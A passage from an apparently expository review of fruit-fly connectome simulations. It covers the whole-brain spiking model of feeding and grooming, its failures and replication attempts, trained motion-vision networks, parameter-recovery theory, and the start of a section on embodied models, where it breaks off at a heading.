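This peaks after about 9 milliseconds, at 0.16 times $A_{ji} W_{syn}$, so one synapse adds at most 0.04 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 synapses would have to act at once to make a resting cell fire. Repeated spikes add up, and a sender firing $f$ times a second holds the average input at $A_{ji} W_{syn} f \tau_s$, which exceeds 7 millivolts once $A_{ji} f$ passes about 5,100. A sender firing at 100 hertz needs 51 synapses to reach that level. A much weaker connection has no effect unless other inputs arrive at the same time, so activity spreads only along strong routes.

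### From sugar to the proboscis

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Several of the same researchers had already traced the circuit that produces this response. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* describes three layers of neurons between the taste cells and the motor neurons.

To simulate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the proboscis fire at random times, at a chosen average rate. Every other neuron started silent. The spikes first reach second-order neurons such as Clavicle and G2N-1. Some of these connect directly to premotor neurons, which synapse onto motor neurons, and others connect through a third-order layer. The premotor neurons, including Roundup, supply about 13% of the synapses onto the motor neuron MN9. When enough of them fire together,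 MN9 reaches its threshold. In a living fly, MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis.

The activity stayed within a small part of the brain. Sugar input at 10 hertz activated 45 neurons, and input at 200 hertz activated 455, or 0.4% of the total.

The researchers had set $W_{syn}$ to make MN9 respond to sugar, so that response is not a prediction. A control experiment is more informative. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 hertz, MN9 fired in every run that used the real connection weights, but in only 1 of 100 runs when the weights were shuffled at random among the connections. The result therefore depends on which connections are strong, although the comparison somewhat favours the real network because the researchers had chosen $W_{syn}$ for it. The model also made MN9 fire more on the side opposite the sugar, although it had not been fitted to do so. This agrees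 with experiments in which flies curve the proboscis towards food they taste on one side.

The next check used ten cell types from the earlier study, each of which makes the proboscis extend when activated. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and activating each type in turn made MN9 fire for eight of them. Experiments had also shown that five of the types are necessary for a fly's normal response to sugar. In the model, silencing three of those five individually cut MN9's firing by more than 20%, the researchers' threshold, and silencing a fourth produced a smaller drop. The result of ten out of ten for sugar slightly overstates the model's accuracy because one of the types, Usnea, responds to water but not to sugar in living flies, as Shiu and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper.

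### The screen of 106 cell types

The largest test covered 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain, including many with no known role in feeding. The researchers used optogenetics to activate each type in ten flies and watched whether the rostrum moved. They then activated the same types in the model at 50 hertz and checked whether MN9 fired. The model had not been fitted to any data from this perturbation test.

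| | Rostrum extended | Rostrum did not extend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 14 | 92 | 106 |

The model predicted the result correctly for 101 of the 106 types, an overall accuracy of 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 92 types, or 87%, only eight percentage points lower.

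Accuracy is a poor measure here, however, because always answering "no" would usually be right but would find none of the activators. The model found 10 of the 14, or 71%, with one false positive. Picking 11 types at random would have found one or two. The model is therefore useful for deciding which cell types to test first, although it missed more than a quarter of the activators.

The 95% figure has been repeated without this context. Eon Systems, a company that has since joined the model to a simulated body, announced that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", according to a repost in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The test covered one movement, and most of the correct predictions were that it would not happen. The 91% figure for all 164 predictions has the same weakness, and it falls to 84% for the 58 or so predictions that remain when the screen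 is excluded.

### Mixed tastes and antennal grooming

Some of the model's best results came from questions the researchers could not already answer. One concerned taste neurons named after their receptor, Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these cells attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution.

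The model also predicted that strong input from bitter-sensing neurons would stop MN9 even when the sugar signal was strong, but that strong input from the Ir94e neurons would not. Experiments with a sugar solution 20 times as concentrated showed the same difference.

In the model, water and sugar share much of their circuitry. At input rates that drove MN9 equally hard, sugar activated 377 neurons and water activated 391, with 250 common to both. Sugar and bitter shared only two. Shiu and colleagues then silenced 11 cell types in thirsty flies. The model had correctly classified five of the six it marked as necessary for the response to water and four of the five it marked as unnecessary. The model also suggested that sugar-sensing neurons might help a fly respond to water, and silencing them made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to it.

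To see whether the model worked outside feeding, the researchers simulated antennal grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae after something disturbs them. They activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, and all four cell types that biologists had already placed in the grooming circuit responded. They then looked for neurons that could drive aDN1, one of the circuit's two output types. Apart from aDN1 itself, they found only four, of which two were already known and two had very weak effects.

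Two groups of the touch neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, form 103 and 78 synapses, respectively, onto a cell called aBN1. Those counts suggest similar effects. In the model, however, JO-CE activated aBN1 strongly and JO-F did not, and calcium imaging in flies confirmed this difference. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1, which may explain the difference, but nobody has tested this explanation. The simulation can therefore provide information that a count of direct synapses does not.

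### What the model gets wrong

Every neuron in the model is silent until input arrives, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. This probably explains why the model fails to predict the effect of a cell type called Phantom. Activating Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, although Phantom is apparently inhibitory. It connects strongly to Scapula, another inhibitory cell, which connects to Roundup, one of the main cells driving MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Scapula normally inhibits Roundup and that Phantom lifts this inhibition. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it does not activate Roundup.

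The obvious remedy is to give the neurons some background activity, but this can make a network unstable. In *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated 20,089 fly neurons with a little random noise in each. The noise alone would have made a neuron fire about once every four minutes. Once connected, the neurons excited one another until their average rate approached 100 hertz within a second, which the researchers compared to a seizure. Making inhibition up to 100 times as strong as excitation delayed the outbursts but did not prevent them. Adding short-term depression, in which a synapse weakens briefly each time it is used, largely controlled them.

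The connections Huang and colleagues used may have been part of the problem. They worked from light-microscope images of neurons from thousands of different flies, and inferred a connection wherever two fibres came close enough after alignment. On a well-studied circuit, this method found 71% of the expected connections. Huang and colleagues studied only the resting state and tested no behaviour. The 2024 model has a far better wiring diagram, but it has no activity at rest, so it does not test whether resting activity would be stable.

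The model fails on Usnea neurons for a different reason. Activating them in a living fly makes the proboscis extend, and silencing them makes the fly respond less to sugar, but the model predicted neither effect. The researchers suspected that Usnea neurons signal with neuropeptides, whereas the model gives them only ordinary synaptic outputs. They reduced the activity of a gene that flies need to process peptides, in Usnea neurons only, and the flies behaved as if those neurons had been silenced.

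The model also has no internal states. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* reports that activating Clavicle or G2N-1 produces more proboscis extension in hungry flies than in fed ones, while activating MN9 produces similar extension in both. Hunger therefore changes how strongly particular cells influence the rest of the circuit. Clavicle also responds to water in flies in a thirst-like state, but not in flies that are only hungry. The model would give the same output for a hungry fly and a fed fly with the same connectome.

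Shiu and colleagues do not trust the absolute firing rates, and recommend comparing conditions instead. The broad predictions are fairly robust. When the researchers changed $W_{syn}$ by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91% to 85% with the lower value and 88% with the higher one. The lower value also made water-sensing neurons affect MN9 much less. Changing glutamate from inhibitory to excitatory harmed the predictions more. Bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer inhibited MN9, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit fly neurons.

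### Tests on walking and reward

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used the model to find out how a walking fly stops. They activated neurons that cause walking together with neurons that cause halting, first in living flies and then in the simulation. One halting type, Foxglove, stopped flies from moving forwards but let them turn on the spot. In the simulation, Foxglove silenced only one of the main output neurons involved, oDN1. A similar comparison pointed to a second output neuron, BDN2.

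The researchers bred flies in which they could control these two types, BDN2 and oDN1. Activating either one made the flies start walking forward. Silencing BDN2 slowed walking flies, but silencing oDN1 had no clear effect. *Connectomes* treats this work as an example of the map suggesting a mechanism rather than confirming a known one.

A type of halting neuron called Brake stopped every kind of walking in real flies, but in the simulation it only partly suppressed the outputs of one walking pathway. This is probably because Brake also acts in the ventral nerve cord, which the FlyWire map does not include. Sapkal and colleagues found that Brake made the leg joints resist movement.

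A study of reward has proved harder to reproduce. Christie, Dadyala and colleagues (2025), in *From perception to valence*, found a pair of neurons, called fox, whose activation flies find rewarding. The team then used the model to trace how a sweet taste might pass through fox to the dopamine neurons that support learning, and in some runs increased $W_{syn}$ above its original value. Silencing fox in the simulation almost eliminated the dopamine neurons' response, and so did silencing one cell type further along the route. Experiments supported both steps, since stimulating fox activated dopamine neurons, and blocking either fox or the later cell type impaired learning in flies.

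In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) tried to repeat the simulation with $W_{syn}$ at up to 0.39 millivolts, 42% above the original. At most 17 of the 307 dopamine neurons responded, compared with about 200 in the original, and silencing fox did not reduce the number. Asis suggests that an unreported setting may explain the difference. The experiments on living flies still support the fox pathway, but the simulation is weaker evidence than it first appeared.

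Asis also tried to reproduce 13 of the original model's results in a version that ignored every connection of fewer than five synapses. Eight were fully reproduced, three partly and two not at all. With the original settings, four of five tests passed and the fifth narrowly failed. The main results therefore seem reproducible, but deleting weak connections affects the outcome even in a model where most of them have little effect on their own.

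### The same settings in another fly

A more demanding test is to run the model on a different animal. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied all of the published settings, unchanged, to a map of another female's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven met the criteria for success that the team had written down in advance.

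Sugar drove MN9 only weakly in this fly, at 1.9 hertz when the taste neurons fired at 200 hertz, and not at all when they fired at 100 hertz or below. Water did not activate MN9 at all. Bitter still suppressed the response to sugar. The weak responses may reflect the map more than the fly. The map contains about 207 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 360 in FlyWire, and Minnick and colleagues note that its software misses many synapses of some cell types. With fewer detected synapses, a $W_{syn}$ of 0.275 millivolts produces weaker connections. This explanation is consistent with Shiu and colleagues' finding that the response to water failed first when they lowered $W_{syn}$. If it is right, the model's one fitted number depends on how a particular team counted synapses, and modellers would need to refit it for each new map.

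Minnick and colleagues found that a pathway could activate its target if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's input synapses. Seven pathways that supplied 0.03% or less failed to do so. Much of this follows from the equations. The 51 synapses needed at 100 hertz are 1.1% of MN9's 4,608 input synapses in the new map. In many cases a modeller could therefore predict the result by counting synapses, without running a simulation. The JO-F neurons in the grooming circuit are an exception, because of the inhibitory cells around them.

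Several failures had identifiable causes outside the wiring diagram:

- The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape jumps, failed to activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly the two are joined by gap junctions, which the map lacks. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection worth about 100 synapses on each side.
- Two types of steering neuron turn a fly partly by reducing activity on one side of the body, which is impossible if the legs' motor neurons are silent. Adding random background input of 2 hertz to every neuron produced the expected reduction, though for one of the two types it fell just short of the preset threshold. The same background wiped out most of the response to sugar.
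- The software predicted that APL, a large neuron that keeps responses to smells sparse, is excitatory. Experiments show that it is inhibitory.

In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that represent odours for learning. In the simulation by Minnick and colleagues, any odour activated about 68% of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. Asis found a similar problem in the FlyWire model, where eight different odour inputs activated almost identical sets of neurons one stage before the Kenyon cells. The main cause in both models was a group of excitatory neurons that spread signals between odour channels. In the animal, these neurons act partly through gap junctions, and treating all their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation makes their effect far too strong. Minnick and colleagues restored realistic activity by cutting one set of these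 synapses to 15% of their original strength. Asis switched 44 of the neurons from excitatory to inhibitory, then made a later set of connections eight times stronger.

### Adding a rule for learning

With smell repaired, Asis could add learning, which the original model lacks because its synapses never change. The only synapses allowed to change were those from Kenyon cells to the output neurons that steer a fly towards or away from an odour. Whenever an odour coincided with dopamine, each synapse onto an "approach" neuron weakened by

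$$\Delta w = \eta\, e\, d\, w_0$$

where $e$ is the firing rate of the Kenyon cell, $d$ is the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, $w_0$ is the synapse's original strength and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The model has no sense of pain, so Asis delivered punishment by making 12 dopamine neurons fire directly.

After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to the punished odour had fallen from 11.3 to 0.3 hertz, while their response to an unpunished odour had shifted about an eighth as much. The network then learned to avoid a second odour almost as well as an untrained network would, and kept most of what it had learned about the first. Training on the second odour harmed the first memory more than an equal period of rest did, but this difference disappeared when Asis restored the weak connections, so the result depended on which connections from the map the model included.

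The experiment shows that the fly's wiring can keep two odours separate well enough for a simple learning rule to work, but not that the model learns as a fly does. Asis took the form of the rule from experiments on flies but chose its speed and the punishment signal by hand.

### Why so simple a model works better in the fly

The sugar circuit suits this kind of model unusually well. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because both the taste neurons' endings and the motor neurons lie within the mapped brain, whereas most behaviour runs through the nerve cord. The route between them is short, and most of its cells are excitatory. The model is usually tested on whether MN9 fires, so errors in timing or exact rate seldom change the result. The circuit also has parallel routes, and silencing single cell types in its later layers did not stop real flies from responding to sugar. A model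 with similar redundancy can probably tolerate a few wrong connections.

These reflexes are also largely innate. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar from one animal to the next, and that wiring determines more of their function than it does in the mammalian cortex, where learning plays a larger role. Researchers can therefore use a map of one fly's brain to predict how other flies respond to sugar, but the map would be much less useful for predicting behaviour that depends on what each animal has learned.

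Differences between the two nervous systems also make the fly easier to simulate. Most fly neurons probably spike, as the model assumes, while most worm neurons seem to pass on graded voltages. A spiking neuron's threshold blocks weak inputs, so errors in weak connections often have no effect. In a graded network, small errors can pass from cell to cell. Important connections in the fly may also contain dozens of synapses, like those onto aBN1, whereas a typical connection in the worm has about five, so miscounting one synapse matters more in the worm.

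The worm's network is also far denser, with 4.6% of its possible connections. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), which describes a version of the fly model for a brain-like chip, reports about 15 million connections among 140,000 neurons, or 0.08% of those possible. A signal can stay within a few hundred cells in the fly, but it can reach almost any neuron in the worm in a few steps.

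Part of the fly model's advantage comes from easier tests. Randi and colleagues scored their worm simulation on the size of the response across thousands of pairs of neurons, most of which had no particular link to a known behaviour. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two well-studied circuits. Their model would probably do badly on the worm test, because they have little confidence in its firing rates. The worm simulation did identify pairs that responded more strongly than average, a task closer to the fly model's. A fair comparison would need a signal atlas for the fly like the one for the worm.

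## Recovering missing values by training fly networks

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their fly model the same settings. Another method finds different settings for different kinds of neuron. The modeller fixes the wiring and has a computer adjust the unmeasured values until the network can perform a task that the real circuit probably performs. If only a few sets of values can do the task with that wiring, the set the computer finds should resemble the animal's.

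The best-developed example is a model of how flies see motion. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained networks with the fly's wiring to detect movement in film clips, without fitting them to any recordings of neurons. The networks then predicted many responses that experimenters had already measured. The networks cover only the motion pathways behind one eye and leave out the central brain, nerve cord and body.

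### Training a network to see motion

A fruit fly's eye has 700 to 900 lenses in a hexagonal grid. Each lens has a column of neurons behind it, wired much like the neighbouring columns. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced together a typical column and its connections from two sets of electron micrographs, then repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The resulting network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

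The model neurons do not spike, and neither do many real neurons in this part of the visual system. The voltage of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_{t(i)} \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{rest}_{t(i)} + \sum_j \alpha_{t(i)t(j)}\,\sigma_{t(i)t(j)}\,N_{ij}\max(0, V_j) + e_i$$

where $t(i)$ is the neuron's type and $e_i$ is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\sigma$ is their sign and $\alpha$ is the strength of a single synapse. The counts came from the connectome. The signs came mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses, with guesses for a minority of types, so the model did depend on some information besides the wiring.

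Lappalainen and colleagues used training to find the time constants $\tau$, the resting voltages $V^{rest}$ and the strengths $\alpha$. All neurons of a type share these values. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron onto a T4 neuron are therefore twice as strong as five, but five synapses between two other types may be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1 to T4. The researchers also calculated how many values they would have had to find under looser assumptions.

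| Assumption added at each step | Values to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| Every column is alike, and neurons of a type share values | 3.0 million |
| Input comes from at most five columns away | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | 55,000 |
| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The first large reduction comes from the repeating structure of the eye. The reduction would be smaller for models of the central brain, which has less of this repetition.

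For training, the researchers used 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel*, for which the true motion at every point is known. They fed short greyscale clips to the photoreceptors and trained the network to estimate the speed and direction of movement across the image. A second, conventional network, the decoder, produced the estimate from the activity of 34 cell types. The decoder received only the activity at a single instant, so it could not compare frames, and the fly network had to detect the motion. After each batch of clips, the computer calculated how a slight increase in each value would change the error, then adjusted every value slightly to reduce the error. It did this about 250,000 times. The researchers repeated the process to produce 50 trained networks and concentrated on the ten with the lowest error.

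### What the networks predicted

Many visual neurons respond more strongly either to brightening or to dimming. Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the cell types in the model. The networks' median prediction was right for all 32, and the network with the lowest task error was right for 30. But training explains little of this accuracy, because networks with the same wiring and random settings also predicted the preferences accurately. A neuron's preference probably depends mostly on how many inhibitory steps separate it from the photoreceptors, since each one reverses the signal.

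Neurons' responses to the direction of motion are a better test of training, because networks with random settings predicted them badly. In a real fly, the first neurons to respond selectively to direction are T4, which respond to moving bright edges, and T5, which respond to moving dark ones. Each comes in four subtypes that prefer different directions. The trained networks correctly predicted this division, and also that the neurons that send signals to T4 and T5 have no preferred direction.

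The best networks also detect motion much as flies appear to. A T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one point in the visual field and slower inhibition from a neighbouring point. An edge moving in the neuron's preferred direction triggers the excitation first, so the inhibition arrives too late to cancel it. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition early enough to suppress the response.

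Lappalainen and colleagues compared the predictions with 26 earlier studies. Most of the predictions they report agreed, although the networks got wrong the direction in which a neuron called Tm4 responds to a flash of light. They also suggested that five cell types not known to detect motion might do so. The agreement is good evidence that the networks can predict activity that was not used to build them. But the comparisons mostly concern average responses to simple stimuli such as flashes and moving edges, which are easier to predict than minutes of continuous activity.

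### Altering the wiring and the task

Lappalainen and colleagues also withheld parts of the wiring diagram and used training to fill them in. Networks based only on which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Networks based on which individual cells connect, but not on how many synapses join them, correctly predicted that T4 and T5 prefer a direction but often predicted the wrong one. Making the four T4 subtypes share one set of values, and likewise for T5, did not worsen the predictions. Sharing values within just three broad groups of cell types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made the predictions about as poor as those of networks with random settings.

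The researchers compared trained networks with untrained ones but did not train any on a different task. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) points out that values found for one task may need refitting for another. The real circuit does more than detect motion, and its neurons keep the same properties across tasks.

Another common test is to swap in different wiring after training, but a drop in performance doesn't show that the fly's wiring is better for the task unless the drop persists after the altered networks are adequately retrained. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) ran the trained motion networks on mirrored and shuffled versions of their wiring. Mirroring did the most harm to the networks that had learned the task best, as one would expect if the trained values suit the particular wiring they were trained with.

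### Several ways to do one task

The 50 networks share the same wiring and do the task about equally well, but some do it with different activity. T4c neurons, which prefer upward motion in real flies, prefer upward motion in some of the networks, downward motion in others, and have no preference in the rest. The average task error was 5.297 for networks with the upward preference, 5.316 for those with the downward preference, and 5.357 for those with none. A network that always reported no motion would have an error of 5.77, according to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*. Measured against that baseline, the networks with the downward preference achieved about 96% of the improvement of those with the upward preference, and the networks with no preference achieved 87%.

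The decoder may be part of the reason. It has 7,427 trained values, ten times as many as the fly network. If a T4c neuron responds to downward motion, the decoder can learn to treat its activity as a signal for "down", because the task rewards a correct answer regardless of which neuron supplies it.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that networks with lower task error had more realistic direction selectivity, with a correlation of 0.60. *FlyHack* examined the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 networks and found that 190 of the 400 were within 45 degrees of the real ones. Random directions would give about 100. Among the ten networks that performed best on the task, 51 of 80 were within 45 degrees. Choosing networks by task performance therefore helps, but more than a third of the preferred directions were still off by more than 45 degrees. *FlyHack* also cites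 a 2026 study by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained the networks and found that similar task performance did not reliably indicate which ones were realistic.

The networks also differ in which neurons they rely on. When *FlyHack* silenced the output of every T4 and T5 neuron, 40 of the networks handled at most two of eight test clips correctly, but two networks still handled six. Silencing these neurons also removed some of the decoder's inputs, so the test can't separate the fly circuit's dependence on the neurons from the decoder's.

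The networks also mostly failed to reproduce a visual illusion. Flies turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients, as if it were moving. For each of the pattern's two orientations, only three of the 50 networks signalled motion in the fly's direction, and none did for both. One possible reason is that training penalised the networks for signalling any motion in a still image. An accurate simulation needs to reproduce the fly's errors too.

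### Why the same wiring allows different activity

A small circuit shows how this can happen. Suppose a signal of 1 reaches two neurons, A and B. Each multiplies the signal by an unknown gain and passes the result through one synapse to a third neuron, C. If the task requires C to reach 10, then

$$g_A + g_B = 10$$

Gains of 5 and 5 satisfy this, and so do gains of 9 and 1. Both circuits do the task, but silencing A lowers C to 5 in the first and to 1 in the second. Recording A is enough to tell them apart, because if A's activity is 9, B's must be 1. If another neuron ran in parallel with A and B, the modeller would need two recordings.

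Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same problem in larger networks with feedback. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons. In simplified form, such networks follow

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,\phi(g_j x_j + b_j)$$

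where $W_{ij}$ is the known wiring and $\phi$ converts a neuron's input into its output. The student does not know the gain $g_j$, which sets how strongly neuron $j$ responds, or the bias $b_j$, which shifts its activity up or down. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student's unknown values until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. They then checked whether it also predicted the rest.

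With a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance. Students that lacked the wiring diagram failed. The minimum number of recordings depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the number of neurons in the network. If a thousand neurons all follow mixtures of three patterns, their activity has three dimensions, and a few well-chosen recordings may reveal most of it. Researchers can also use the theory to estimate which neurons are the most useful to record next.

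Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the motion networks in which T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. The networks selected by this one measurement also had the right light preferences for Mi4 and Mi9, two of the neurons that inhibit T4.

A student can predict activity well without recovering every value, because some neuron settings barely affect a network's dynamics, as *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) notes.

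Lappalainen and colleagues ran a similar test, but trained the networks on a task instead of fitting them to recordings. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but unknown strengths. When the networks had 10% of their possible connections, the activity of a neuron and its copy had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80% the correlation was only 0.38, because denser wiring leaves more strengths to find and more ways to do the task. Giving the copies a rough estimate of each strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. The fly brain has only about 0.08% of its possible connections, which should make its activity easier to recover. However, the digit networks passed signals in one direction only, without the loops found throughout the brain.

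### Where a brain may not fit the theory

A student network whose neurons work like the teacher's has an advantage that no brain model shares. The equation above also includes only signals that travel along the known wiring, so it leaves out peptide signals like those in the worm.

The student's wiring is also exactly right. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar based one of the networks they tested on the circuit that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that reconstructions of this circuit can differ from each other about as much as the circuits of different flies do, and that models trained on one reconstruction fail on another.

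The number of recordings needed may also be larger than it looks. A fly turning on the spot may use only a few patterns of activity, but it probably uses many more as it feeds, walks, courts and learns, so recordings that are sufficient for one behaviour may not be sufficient for the others. The wiring and the recordings also usually come from different animals.

### Predicting a neuron that stops grooming

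Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues trained a network that predicted the effect of a perturbation before anyone had tried it (*Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming*, 2024). To clean one antenna, a fly sweeps it with both forelegs, tilts its head, and lifts the other antenna out of the way. Amputating or immobilising some of these body parts did not stop the others from moving together, so the researchers looked in the brain for the source of the coordination.

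They began with neurons already linked to grooming and added others strongly connected to them, for a total of 827. They fixed the wiring and the signs of the connections, then trained the time constants, resting voltages and synaptic strengths so that simulated touch on the antennae would produce the head and antenna movements they had filmed in ten flies. The networks were therefore trained on recorded behaviour instead of an assumed task. The connectome differs between the left and right sides of the brain, partly because of reconstruction errors, so they made the two sides identical before training. Networks trained on the original wiring favoured one side even when both antennae received the same touch.

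All 30 training runs reached a low error. But a motor neuron called aMN4, which probably lifts the antenna the fly is not cleaning, responded consistently on the expected side in only six of the resulting networks. Özdil and colleagues concentrated on three of those six. As with the motion networks, a low training error was not enough to identify the most realistic networks.

The researchers then activated and silenced neurons in these networks. An inhibitory type called c23 seemed to be central. Each c23 neuron inhibits the excitatory grooming circuit on its own side, and c23 neurons on opposite sides inhibit each other, much like the two cells in the switch described earlier. The results suggested that c23 suppresses movements that would interfere with grooming one antenna.

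The model identified ten neuron types as likely to matter, including c23, which nobody had previously linked to grooming. The team later activated c23 with light in living flies and published the result in Nature Communications. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) reports that the flies stopped grooming almost immediately, as the model had predicted.

Özdil told John that c23 was essential for grooming, but the experiment activated c23, and only silencing it would show whether the fly needs it. Because activation stopped grooming altogether, the experiment also didn't test the more specific hypothesis, drawn from the model, that c23 helps determine which antenna the fly lifts. A biologist might also have guessed the result from the wiring, since c23 directly inhibits the grooming circuit. The experiment is still a success for the model on the perturbation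 test, though for one cell type and one behaviour.

### When training finds the fly's own solution

A network with a fly's wiring can learn tasks that no fly performs if it has enough free values. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gave every connection its own trainable strength and taught the network to add numbers such as 38 and 45. So a network's success at a task is not evidence that the real circuit performs it. The motion model probably reached a realistic solution partly because it had only 734 free values and biologists already knew that its circuit detects motion. Nobody can yet state the task that clearly for most of the brain.

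The choice of test also matters, because many wrong wiring diagrams would let a trained model match the overall level of activity. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* simulated a fly larva's wiring without training anything. Almost any network with the same number and strength of connections per neuron amplified its input to a similar degree, but where the signals went depended on the exact wiring.

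Comparisons with random wiring have a similar weakness. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) tested how well fly wiring could judge whether an image contained more blue or yellow dots. In the least constrained random versions, nearly every neuron became active by the second step. The fly's wiring could outperform such a network just by limiting the spread of activity, even if its detailed circuits had nothing to do with counting.

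### Training on wiring and recordings together

Recordings can rule out solutions that a task allows. The worm model of Creamer and colleagues combined wiring data with recordings, and similar work has begun on larger brains. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* describes BrainTrace, a 2026 training method that its developers applied to a spiking model with FlyWire's wiring. They modelled the activity of whole brain regions in a resting fly and the correlations between regions. Regional activity constrains single neurons only weakly, because many combinations of cell activity can give the same total.

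Researchers have mapped the wiring and recorded the activity of nearly 12,000 neurons in one piece of mouse visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks based on these data did better at decision-making tasks than networks without biological constraints. Better task performance is weak evidence that each model neuron behaves like its real counterpart. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes a more relevant test, in which networks were trained on recordings from mice. Those with biological constraints predicted the effects of manipulating neurons with light better than standard networks did.

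All the fly models above treat the connectome as fixed, so training cannot restore a missing synapse. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome as a starting estimate instead. Experimenters would stimulate neurons with light, measure the responses, and use them to correct the estimate of how strongly each neuron affects the others. Because the experimenters choose the stimulation, activity in neurons they cannot see should not bias the results. The paper's analysis of the wiring also suggests that much of the fly brain's activity takes place in small, largely independent circuits. If so, researchers could correct the estimate one circuit at a time.

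## Connecting the models to simulated bodies

Most of the fly models described so far have no body. Researchers activate some neurons and record from others, whereas a living fly's movements change what it senses next. In 2026 several groups joined fly brain models to simulated bodies, and some of the results looked lifelike. These results are hard to interpret because the software that links the network to the body can often produce lifelike movement by itself.

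### The loop and its unmeasured links

An embodied model repeats one cycle many times per simulated second. Software converts the simulated body's joint angles, points of contact, and any light or odour reaching it into firing rates for the matching sensory neurons. The network runs for a short step, and software converts the activity of its motor neurons into forces at the joints. A physics program then calculates how the body moves, and the cycle starts again from the new position. *The embodied brain* describes this as nested feedback, with one loop through the body and a wider one through the surroundings.

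For a single joint at angle $q$, the physics step solves an equation of roughly this form:

$$I\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = \tau_{muscle} - b\frac{dq}{dt} - k(q - q_0) + \tau_{ext}$$

Here $I$ measures how hard the limb is to turn, $b$ is the damping, $k$ is the joint's stiffness around its resting angle $q_0$, and $\tau_{ext}$ is the twisting force, or torque, from gravity and the ground. A scan of a fly's body gives a fair estimate of $I$. The other properties are much less certain, especially the muscle torque $\tau_{muscle}$ that a given pattern of spikes produces. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) took several muscle values from other insects, including the proportions of a stick insect's leg muscle.

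The sensory side has similar gaps. Muñoz Arias guessed that the position sensors in a fly's leg fire at up to 200 spikes a second. With that maximum, the simulated leg resisted being pushed, as a real one does, but the reflex disappeared when the maximum was 100.

Modellers often avoid these unknowns by using a trained controller, an artificial neural network that turns simple commands into joint movements. One common training method is deep reinforcement learning. The controller produces slightly different movements, a program scores each by how closely it matches recordings of real flies, and the program then adjusts the controller to make high-scoring movements more likely. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks and flies, controlled by a network trained on real flies' movements. That fly moves without a connectome, so lifelike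 movement alone cannot show that a connectome is contributing to a simulation's behaviour.

### Eon Systems' fly

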